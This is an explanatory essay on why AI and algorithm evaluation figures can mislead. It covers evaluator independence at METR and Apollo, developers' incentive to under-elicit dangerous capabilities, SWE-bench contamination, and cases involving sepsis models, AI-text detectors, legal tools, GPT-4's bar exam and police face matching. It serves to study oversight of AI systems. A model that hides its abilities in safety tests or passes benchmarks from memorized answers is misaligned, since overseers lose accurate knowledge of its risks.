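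Some reports lose less to redaction. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement is one of the most useful things an evaluator can include, because it tells readers whether the public evidence is enough to support the verdict.

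Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. OpenAI therefore cannot hide that there is a disagreement, though it may be able to keep the substance private.

OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles the company set out in September include time to fix a problem before evaluators publish it. A delay is sensible when a report would teach attackers how to exploit a weakness, but harder to justify if it lasts until after customers have adopted the model.

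#### Can these evaluators be independent?

Several safety researchers say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors have very narrow access and cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage employees from reporting a problem. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that such work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-like".

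In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has given METR. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

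Gyges is right that METR cannot act as a regulator. None of these evaluators meets the Gujarat standard either, since the labs helped choose all of them and nobody has announced routine back-checks of their work. But a social tie does not make a finding false, and METR has published conclusions awkward for Anthropic. The agreements also improve on METR's gpt-oss review, which METR could not publish without OpenAI's approval. Readers can put reasonable weight on what these evaluators report, but should be more cautious about problems they do not mention, especially in areas they could not examine.

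### When a low score suits the developer

Developers usually want high scores. But in tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, they have a reason to prefer low ones, because a high score may require them to add safeguards or delay a release. A tester can then make the model look safer than it is by not trying very hard to elicit the ability.

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability with good instructions, suitable tools, enough attempts and sometimes extra training. Poor elicitation lowers the score, and so can a plain harness, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games. If the games had measured a dangerous ability, the plain harness would have made the model look safer.

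Suppose a harmless model would get a reassuring result 95% of the time, and a dangerous one would get the same result 60% of the time in a hurried test. The ratio is 95/60, or about 1.6, so a reader who started at even odds should now be only 61% confident that the model is harmless. If a thorough test would miss a dangerous model only 10% of the time, the ratio would be 9.5, and the same score should raise the reader's confidence to 90%.

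Many outside tests have been hurried. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists how long testers had before several releases. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max over two weeks in November 2025. SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, had eight days with early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, received Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch in September 2025. METR also had relatively little time with OpenAI's o3 and warned that higher scores were possible "with more elicitation effort", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

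A developer can instead try hard to make its model look dangerous. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b by training copies of it for harmful tasks in biology and cybersecurity, since anyone who downloaded the model could do the same. METR paid particular attention to one of the biology tests, ProtocolQA. The earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so weak elicitation on that test alone might have kept a model below OpenAI's "High" risk level. METR recommended training the model on material more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI did so.

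METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight, apparently because it considered one of the nine only partly addressed. That recommendation concerned the scores that would place a model in the High category. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks but did not share them. Because OpenAI keeps them private, outsiders cannot check whether it changed them after getting its results.

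#### Where METR and Anthropic disagreed

In 2026 Anthropic and METR reached different conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for this risk, so here too the lower estimate is more reassuring.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR, which had read the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

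In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

In a separate October assessment of how fast the models themselves were improving, METR estimated that Anthropic was raising their ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR's estimate is too uncertain to establish that Anthropic was wrong.

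Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with a figure of 1.97, but readers could not tell from it how close the company might be to doubling its pace. The disagreement became known because METR could compare the public report with the private one. An evaluator with no ties or access to Anthropic would have had only the public sentence.

### What disclosure can repair

An evaluator that cannot avoid a conflict of interest can at least describe it, along with the weaknesses of its test. IB², the Iterate Business Intelligence Benchmark, illustrates how far this helps. Stenstrom and his two coauthors work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI software to businesses. They scored eleven AI systems on 128 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, charts, software tools and databases. Such a vendor may have a commercial interest in which systems score highest.

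Stenstrom and colleagues are unusually open about what their scores depend on. They ran one model, with the same weights (the numbers that training produces), through two hosting companies and got 26.12 from the first and 62.25 from the second. The first host accepted only four images per request, although some tasks needed thirteen, and the second cut off long answers. Because the paper reports these limits, readers can tell that 26.12 is not a measure of the model's ability.

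They also disclose that four of the seven task groups no longer separate the top six systems, and that they ran each configuration only once. They put systems in groups where the evidence is too weak for an exact ranking. All of this helps readers avoid conclusions that the data don't support.

Disclosure does not remove the effect of the company's choices. Iterate.ai designed the tasks, wrote the marking rules and keeps the test set secret. Secrecy reduces the risk of contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks suit the kind of system the company prefers. Stenstrom and colleagues acknowledge that readers cannot disprove the results of a private test. They also withhold the name of one hosting company because its terms forbid benchmarking, so nobody else could reproduce that result even with the tasks.

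A reader also can't tell from a conflict of interest alone how large the bias is, or whether there is any. Subtracting ten points from every vendor's score would be unfair to careful vendors and might still leave careless ones with scores that are too high. Iterate.ai could provide better evidence without publishing its tasks by letting an evaluator it did not choose rerun a random sample of them and publish the scores, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings.

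## How can the choice of test cases and comparisons flatter a system?

An honest evaluator can still produce a flattering score if the test cases suit the product. The cases may resemble the data the developer used to build the system, or cover only part of the advertised use. The answers may have leaked into the model's training data. A weak baseline can also make an ordinary score look exceptional. In most of the examples below, the original figure was correct for what it measured, but buyers took it to describe something else. Buyers can often detect this problem by running the product on 100 to 200 of their own cases.

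### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, offers hospitals a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and checked it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

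Researchers usually grade such a model by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. This was an external validation, a test on cases from somewhere that played no part in the system's development. The AUC was 0.63, "substantially worse" than Epic had reported.

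Epic's large sample could not prevent this, because the main problem was how Epic had defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone. The Michigan team used a clinical definition. The model also used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that reacts to the order can look accurate without telling the doctor anything new.

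Across several external validations, the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Michigan's result therefore did not establish how well the model would perform elsewhere either.

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust using their own patient records. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) then tested it on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems.

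| Health system | AUC of version 2 | Share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 38.9% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 44.2% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 71.5% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 60.3% |

Epic's figures held up in the 2026 study. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh worked on both the 2026 study and the critical 2021 one, so the better result is unlikely to be due to a friendlier tester.

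The table also shows how much the choice of hospital can change a score. Sepsis that patients already have when they arrive seems easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a long stay. A maker that tested only at MetroHealth could truthfully report 0.92 to a hospital where the system would score 0.82.

Two features of the 2026 test probably helped version 2. Epic had trained it on the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, and the researchers used the same definition to judge its predictions. They also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet. At Michigan, this removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases from the test. The AUC therefore excludes these patients, for whom the model gives no reliable warning.

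A reader of a maker's report can check which hospitals the model was tested at and how the outcome was defined. If every hospital also supplied training data, or if the definition comes from billing records, the reported figure may not carry over to another hospital. A hospital can test this with little effort by running the model on the records of 100 past patients who had sepsis and 100 who didn't, using only data from before the sepsis began. If the true AUC were 0.63, a test of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.08, small enough to rule out a figure above 0.8. The test is still worth running because more than 100 healthcare organizations were using the first version of the model in August 2025.

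### An AI-text detector and the wrong kind of writing

Workado sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. The company advertised 98.3% accuracy and aimed the tool mainly at marketers, students and other writers. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, accused Workado of deceiving customers.

According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado had not built the model behind its detector. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for free. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT, and named it "RoBERTa-academic-detector". But Workado told customers that the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries, and that the tool worked on text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4.

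The students had tested their model on both academic and non-academic writing and published all the results, but Workado used only the academic figure. On non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it detected 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The FTC's press release confused these last two numbers. It gave 53% as the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content and quoted an official who said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is only the share of AI texts that the model caught. If that figure and the 74.5% overall accuracy come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have been right about 95.8% of the human ones, since the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5. The detector was far worse than Workado claimed, but in that case it would have wrongly flagged only about 4% of human texts, compared with half for a coin toss.

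Workado settled, and the FTC made its order final in August 2025. The company may no longer make accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence. It must also post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025). Buyers of any detector could ask for a similar description and check what was in the test set, which in this case was research abstracts. The original model, which could be found online, also had the word "academic" in its name.

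### Legal research tools and a narrow promise

An advertised figure can also mislead when the maker counts only one kind of error. By early 2024, courts had punished lawyers for filing briefs that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Sellers of legal databases responded with tools that search real legal documents and have a language model write an answer from the results. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its tool, Lexis+ AI. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival database Westlaw, said the method cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

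Neither company had published clear evidence for these claims, according to *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, put 202 questions to the tools and checked the answers by hand. They registered the full set in advance to avoid picking questions that the tools would fail. The set had 80 general legal questions, 70 about particular courts or recent changes in the law, 30 about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 that contained a false assumption.

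Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated something false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and answered 65% accurately. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33% and answered 42% accurately, partly because its answers were longer. Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times and granted it only after they published their first results.

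LexisNexis could still defend its slogan by reading it narrowly. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it described a real case with a real citation, but Wilgarten is fictional and another judge wrote the opinion. A test that only checked whether each link led to a real document would have passed this answer. LexisNexis later wrote that its promise was "not perfection" but that all linked citations were hallucination-free.

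The Stanford figures also don't measure everyday error rates. A law firm that rarely asks about recent changes in the law might see fewer mistakes. With 202 questions, the margin of error is about 5 points for Lexis+ AI and 6 or 7 for Westlaw. According to TaxProf Blog, Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed lower error rates for the Westlaw tool, and both sets of results could be right if the tests used different questions.

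These results are now dated. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study does not cover the newer products, LexisNexis's Protégé and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, both from 2025. A later outside test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), gave much better results for other tools. It put 200 legal research questions to ChatGPT and three specialist products. All four scored within four points of each other and above the human lawyers, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). One of the specialist products, Alexi, advertises its 80% accuracy in that test against 71% for the lawyers.

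However, Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were missing. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public. A firm considering Protégé or CoCounsel therefore can't rely on either study.

Such a firm should look for where the seller defines "error". If there is no definition, the firm should assume the narrowest meaning. It can then ask the tool 100 questions from finished cases, where its lawyers already know the answers, and read every source the tool cites. This takes longer than checking that the sources exist, but it is the only way to catch an answer like the one about Judge Wilgarten.

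### Answers in the training data

A model can score well on a coding test because its training data included the solutions. Researchers call this contamination, and developers can cause it by accident when they train on text from the public internet. Wohnig and colleagues cite an audit in which GPT-4 could fill in hidden answers from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, 57% of the time.

An important recent case is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024 and which became a standard measure of programming ability. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the repair, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. Programmers had posted the original fixes online long before, and AI developers often train models on code from those projects, so a model may have already seen the fixes.

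In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its researchers had used GPT-5 to question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each problem and draw out anything they had memorized. For at least some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem's wording. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of both the problem and its fix, including line numbers.

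OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 problems that its older model o3 often failed, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests rejected correct fixes because they required a function name that wasn't in the bug report. A model that has memorized the original fix can supply the name, so contamination helps most on these faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning included a setting that the hidden tests required and that appeared in the software's later release notes.

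The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. If a model could solve them only by remembering the answers, an uncontaminated model could score at most 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so any further gains would have been hard to interpret.

OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added to scores on the older benchmark. It recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The low starting score can't be used to measure contamination in the older benchmark, because the new problems were also harder.

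OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. A model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of those broken tasks. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete fix would pass. To pass others, a model would have had to guess or remember a requirement that the instructions left out.

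A reader can judge the risk of contamination by comparing the date the benchmark's answers became public with the date the model's training data ends. A careful report also describes how the developer searched its training data for test questions. Leaving this out doesn't prove contamination, but a score on an old public benchmark deserves little trust without it. A software company can avoid the problem by testing a model on 100 bugs that its own engineers have recently fixed in private code. This also checks whether the benchmark score carries over to the company's own work. Epoch AI warns that SWE-bench Verified might not generalize well to private code.

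### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer in the US, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The score was about 298 out of 400, and how impressive that is depends on who else took the exam.

The bar exam's administrators do not publish percentiles. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that GPT-4's reported 90th-percentile rank matched a chart from the February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score much lower than test-takers overall. Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 would rank in other groups.

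| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. The last row follows from the one above it. About 62% of first-time test-takers scored below GPT-4, and about 31% scored below 270, the most common pass mark. Among those who passed, then, (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or 45%, scored below GPT-4. This calculation supports the 45% in the paper's results rather than the 48% in its abstract. These estimates assume that scores follow a bell curve, so they could be off by a few points.

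Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice part and got nearly the same result, 75.6% correct against the original 75.7%. He had more doubts about the essay scores. The original graders were lawyers without reported training in bar exam grading. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample good answers instead of using the official marking guide, and at first they knew which essays came from GPT-4.

Two of the original researchers, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, stood by the 90th-percentile figure, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with people who took the exam before the pandemic, which may have set later students back. Neither point addresses the main objection, that February test-takers are an unusually weak group. Their two coauthors worked for Casetext, which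 built legal software on GPT-4 and so had an interest in a high ranking.

There was a clue in OpenAI's technical report, which attributed its remaining percentiles to "official score distributions" but listed no source that covered the bar exam. A reader who sees "better than 90% of people" should check whether a footnote identifies those people, and use the raw score if none does.

Newer comparisons with lawyers need the same care. The lawyers in the Vals AI test worked without generative AI, so a law firm that already uses ChatGPT should compare a new product with its lawyers using ChatGPT.

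### Scores copied from other companies' reports

Most AI comparisons are between models, and developers often copy their rivals' scores from reports that may have used a different harness. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models (models that anyone can download), chosen at random from 64. Only 8 reports used one setup to rerun all the models they compared, while 22 copied some or all of the rival scores from elsewhere. Only 8 included any third-party evaluation.

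Two AI models read the reports and a third settled their disagreements. A program checked that their quotations were real, but no person had checked their judgements. The two models agreed fairly well on these particular questions, so the counts are probably close to correct. The counts may not apply to closed models like GPT-6 Astra, which the study did not cover.

These developers had less excuse than most, because anyone can download a rival's open-weight model and run it. The French company Mistral did this for Mistral 7B, and wrote in its report that it had rerun all benchmarks "with our own evaluation pipeline for fair comparison". Readers can look for a statement like this, usually near the main results table. Rerunning the benchmarks removes accidental differences in testing, but the developer still has an advantage because it knows best how to get good results from its own model.

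The way benchmark authors select questions can also favor some models. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of two models that each solve half of all tasks. If the benchmark keeps only tasks that model A solves and model B fails, A scores 100% and B scores zero, although they are equally good. Wohnig and colleagues object that Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge, kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. Any new model then has an advantage over those five. A reader can check for this in the section of a benchmark's paper on collecting and filtering questions.

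### When a maker's own data are good enough

Makers can reasonably answer that they must test on the data available to them. Before a product launches, it has no customers whose cases they could use. Medical records are private, expert marking is expensive, and no test set can represent every possible buyer.

This defense works when the maker limits its claim to the kind of cases it tested and keeps those cases out of training. The Norwegian students met this standard. They used academic text, named their model accordingly, and published its weaker results on other writing. Workado used the same measurements to justify a claim they could not support.

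The maker's data may also be enough when conditions of use hardly vary, as with a machine that reads one standard printed form. Hospitals vary much more. Epic's figures for the second version of its model held up at four health systems, but all four had first adjusted the model using their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not say how it performs without that step, and they still advise each hospital to run its own test.

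The defense gets weaker as more customers use a product. Once hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's first version, the company no longer had to rely on its original records and could have asked some of those hospitals to help test the product. A maker that advertises a product for a new use should likewise have evidence from that use, or say plainly that it has none.

### A buyer's own test

Suppose a marketing agency is considering a text detector with an advertised accuracy of 98%. The agency tests it on 100 articles that its staff wrote before ChatGPT existed and 100 similar articles written by several current language models. The detector correctly classifies 97 of the human articles and 53 of the AI articles, an overall accuracy of 75%.

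The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion *p* from *n* cases is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/200) = 0.06

The detector's accuracy on such texts is therefore probably between 69% and 81%. The advertised 98% is far above this range, so the agency can reject the claim for its own kind of writing after perhaps a day's work.

It should also look at the AI and human articles separately. The detector caught 53% of the AI articles, with a margin of error of about 10 points, and wrongly flagged 3 of the 100 human articles. The simple formula for the margin of error works badly so close to zero, but the more suitable Wilson interval puts the false positive rate between 1% and 8.5%. An agency that wants to avoid wrongly accusing its writers might accept these results, but one that wants to catch most AI text would not.

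The margin shrinks slowly as the test grows.

| Number of cases | Margin if the product gets 75% right | Margin if it gets 95% right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±12 points | ±6 points |
| 100 | ±8.5 points | ±4.3 points |
| 200 | ±6 points | ±3 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.7 points | ±1.4 points |

A test of 200 cases will expose a gap like Workado's but can't distinguish a product that is 98% accurate from one that is 96% accurate. It also works poorly for rare events if the buyer picks cases at random. If 4% of patients develop sepsis, 200 random patients will include only about eight with sepsis. The hospital should instead choose 100 patients with sepsis and 100 without. It should report the two error rates separately, because the overall accuracy in such a sample won't match the accuracy on its wards.

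The buyer can easily bias its own test too. It should pick both messy and clean cases, and write down the right answers, before it sees any output. It should also hide the cases from the seller, who could otherwise adjust the product to fit them.

A buyer can get a fair comparison with little extra work by running its current tool on the same cases. Only the cases that one tool gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If the new tool alone is right on 30 of 200 cases and the old one alone is right on 15, the new tool leads by 15 cases, or 7.5 points. The margin of error is about 6.5 points, so the new tool is probably better, but its true lead could be from 1 to 14 points.

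## What can a missing threshold or subgroup breakdown hide?

A system's error rates depend on its threshold and can differ greatly between groups of people. A developer that publishes a single accuracy figure leaves out both kinds of variation, even if the figure is correct. In a 2025 test of face-matching software used by British police, the false positive rate ranged from zero to 32.6% across five thresholds. At one threshold, the rate averaged 2.7%, but it was 9.9% for Black women and almost zero for white people.

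### One system at two thresholds

British police try to identify suspects by comparing their pictures with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The Home Office, the government department that buys the face-matching software from Cognitec, paid for an outside test of it. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches of a database of about 180,000 images, 3,513 for people whose photo was in it and 3,914 for people whose photo was not.

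The table shows the results at two thresholds, scaled to 1,000 searches of each kind.

| | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the database: found | 990 | 998 |
| Person in the database: missed | 10 | 2 |
| Person not in the database: nobody returned | 973 | 674 |
| Person not in the database: a stranger returned | 27 | 326 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds eight more people but produces 299 more searches that return a stranger, or about 37 for each extra person found. Raising it to 0.90 eliminates these false matches, but the software then misses 8.1% of the people it should find. A seller could truthfully advertise that the software finds 99.8% of people and that it makes no false matches, even though no threshold in the test achieves both.

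The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at "the operational setting used by police", but it doesn't name the setting or give its false positive rate. Readers can infer almost nothing from that hit rate about how often the police see the wrong face, because the laboratory measured hit rates of about 99% or more at thresholds of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, where the false positive rates were 2.7%, 13.1% and 32.6%. The hit rate is also above 99% with no threshold, when every search for someone who isn't in the database returns strangers.

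### Why the size of the database matters

A search compares one photo with every photo in the database, so a larger database gives the software more chances to make a false match. If each comparison has a chance *p* of a false match, a search of *N* photos of other people produces *N* × *p* false matches on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The table uses a false match rate of one in a million.

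| Photos in the database | Average false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 (the ACLU's test of Amazon's software) | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| 180,000 (the laboratory's test) | 0.18 | 16% |
| 19 million (the Police National Database) | 19 | Almost 100% |
| 2.8 billion (Clearview in 2019) | 2,800 | Almost 100% |

A small error rate that is acceptable in the first row is far too high in the last. To keep the chance of a false match at 2.5% in a search of 2.8 billion photos, the false match rate per comparison would have to be about one in 112 billion.

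The percentages assume that comparisons are independent, which is not quite true. The laboratory's 180,000 images came from about 116,000 people, so a suspect's lookalike might match several times. Some faces also resemble many others. False matches therefore tend to cluster, which makes the chance of at least one false match lower than the formula gives, although a search that produces one may return several strangers. Clustering doesn't affect the averages in the middle column.

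The laboratory's false positive rates can't be applied directly to police searches because the police database is about 106 times larger than the one in the test. If the comparisons were independent and the photos similar, by the same arithmetic the 0.2% false positive rate at a threshold of 0.85 would become 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁶, or about 19%, and the 2.7% rate at 0.80 would become about 94%. These estimates are rough, but even if they were off by a lot, the real rates would be far above those in the test.

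### What a maker should disclose about its threshold

A threshold is useful to a reader only if the maker also gives the size of the database and both error rates at that threshold. Clearview's fixed threshold of 99.6% came with neither error rate. The maker should also state whether its customers use the same threshold, which was the main point of dispute between Amazon and the ACLU.

Readers also need to know who chose the threshold and when, because someone who has already seen the scores can pick whichever threshold makes the results look best. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the replacement software, *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), every correct match scored at least 3,981 and no false match scored above 3,051. Someone who had seen those scores could pick any threshold between the two numbers and report no misses and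 no false positives for every group in the test.

The laboratory said it had found this range from the scores themselves. To check whether a threshold such as 3,500 works in practice, researchers would need to fix it in advance and try it on new photos. The police database contains many more potential lookalikes, some of whom might score above 3,500. Blurred pictures from security cameras might also cause correct matches to score below it.

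The Home Office's summary of this result correctly stated that the new software "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". Within days, a spokesperson told reporters that the software "has no statistically significant bias", according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The spokesperson left out the qualification about settings, but at a threshold of 7,727, Idemia's software missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men, a statistically significant difference.

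### How an average hides a group

A system that is 99% accurate on nine-tenths of cases and 89% accurate on the rest has an overall accuracy of 98% (0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 89%). Its error rate on the smaller group is 11%, eleven times the rate on the larger group.

A reader who has only the overall figure can still calculate how badly the system might do on a group. If overall accuracy is 98%, the error rate for a group that makes up 10% of the cases could be as high as 20%, if all the errors were in that group. For a group that makes up 2% of the cases, the system could be wrong every time.

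A subgroup breakdown that reports only accuracy may also hide differences between groups, because accuracy combines missed matches with false ones. Suppose a company tests face-matching software on two groups, running 500 searches for people in the database and 500 for people who are not in it for each group. For the first group, the software misses 45 people and returns a stranger five times. For the second, it misses five people and returns a stranger 45 times. Accuracy is 95% for both groups, but the false positive rate is 1% for the first and 9% for the second.

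Similarly, when Cognitec's software was tested with no threshold, it ranked the right person first in 99.91% of searches, and the result was almost identical for every group. At a threshold of 0.80, it found 99.4% of Black women and 98.6% of white women. The false positive rates were very different, but a reader who didn't see them might think the software worked slightly better for Black women.

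| Group | Threshold 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| Everyone | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |

A breakdown by race or sex alone would understate the largest problem, which was false matches for Black women. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 5.5% for Black people and 3.8% for women, but both averages combine Black women with people for whom the software made far fewer false matches. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

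Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes these differences but creates others. At that setting the software missed 17.0% of Black men and 1.0% of Asian men. The National Physical Laboratory considers misses less serious than false matches in police searches, because the people at risk are those the software wrongly returns from the database as possible suspects. On a phone or a front door, however, a miss locks the owner out. A fair comparison between groups therefore needs both error rates at the threshold the customer will use.

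### Small groups and wide margins

The test included 60 Black women. Their false positive rate was 9.9%, with a standard error of 2.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 15%. The laboratory had several photos of each woman, which makes roughly 590 searches if these women had the average number of photos. If those searches had been independent, the standard error would have been only about 1.2 points. But a woman who resembles someone in the database will often be mismatched in several photos, so the precision of the estimate depends more on the number of women than on the number of photos.

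News reports said the false match rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women. That ratio is much less certain than the difference between the rates. The rate for white women was 0.1%, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, as would happen if all the false matches came from one person's photos. If a second white woman's photos had also produced false matches, the ratio might have been half as large. The ratio also falls to 12 at a threshold of 0.75 and to about 5 at 0.70, even though the gap in percentage points grows. The software made many more false matches for Black women at all of these thresholds.

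A small test can also miss a real difference. At one of the lower thresholds for Idemia's software, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. The laboratory found no statistically significant variation across the six race and sex groups (*p* = 0.068). One of its criteria for calling a system equitable is that differences between groups are not significant. This criterion is too lenient for small tests, because a biased system passes more easily when fewer people are tested.

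A test needs many people to detect a modest difference between groups. If the true error rates are 1% for one group and 2% for another, it needs about 2,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The size of each group and a margin of error are therefore more useful to the reader than a statement that the researchers found no significant difference.

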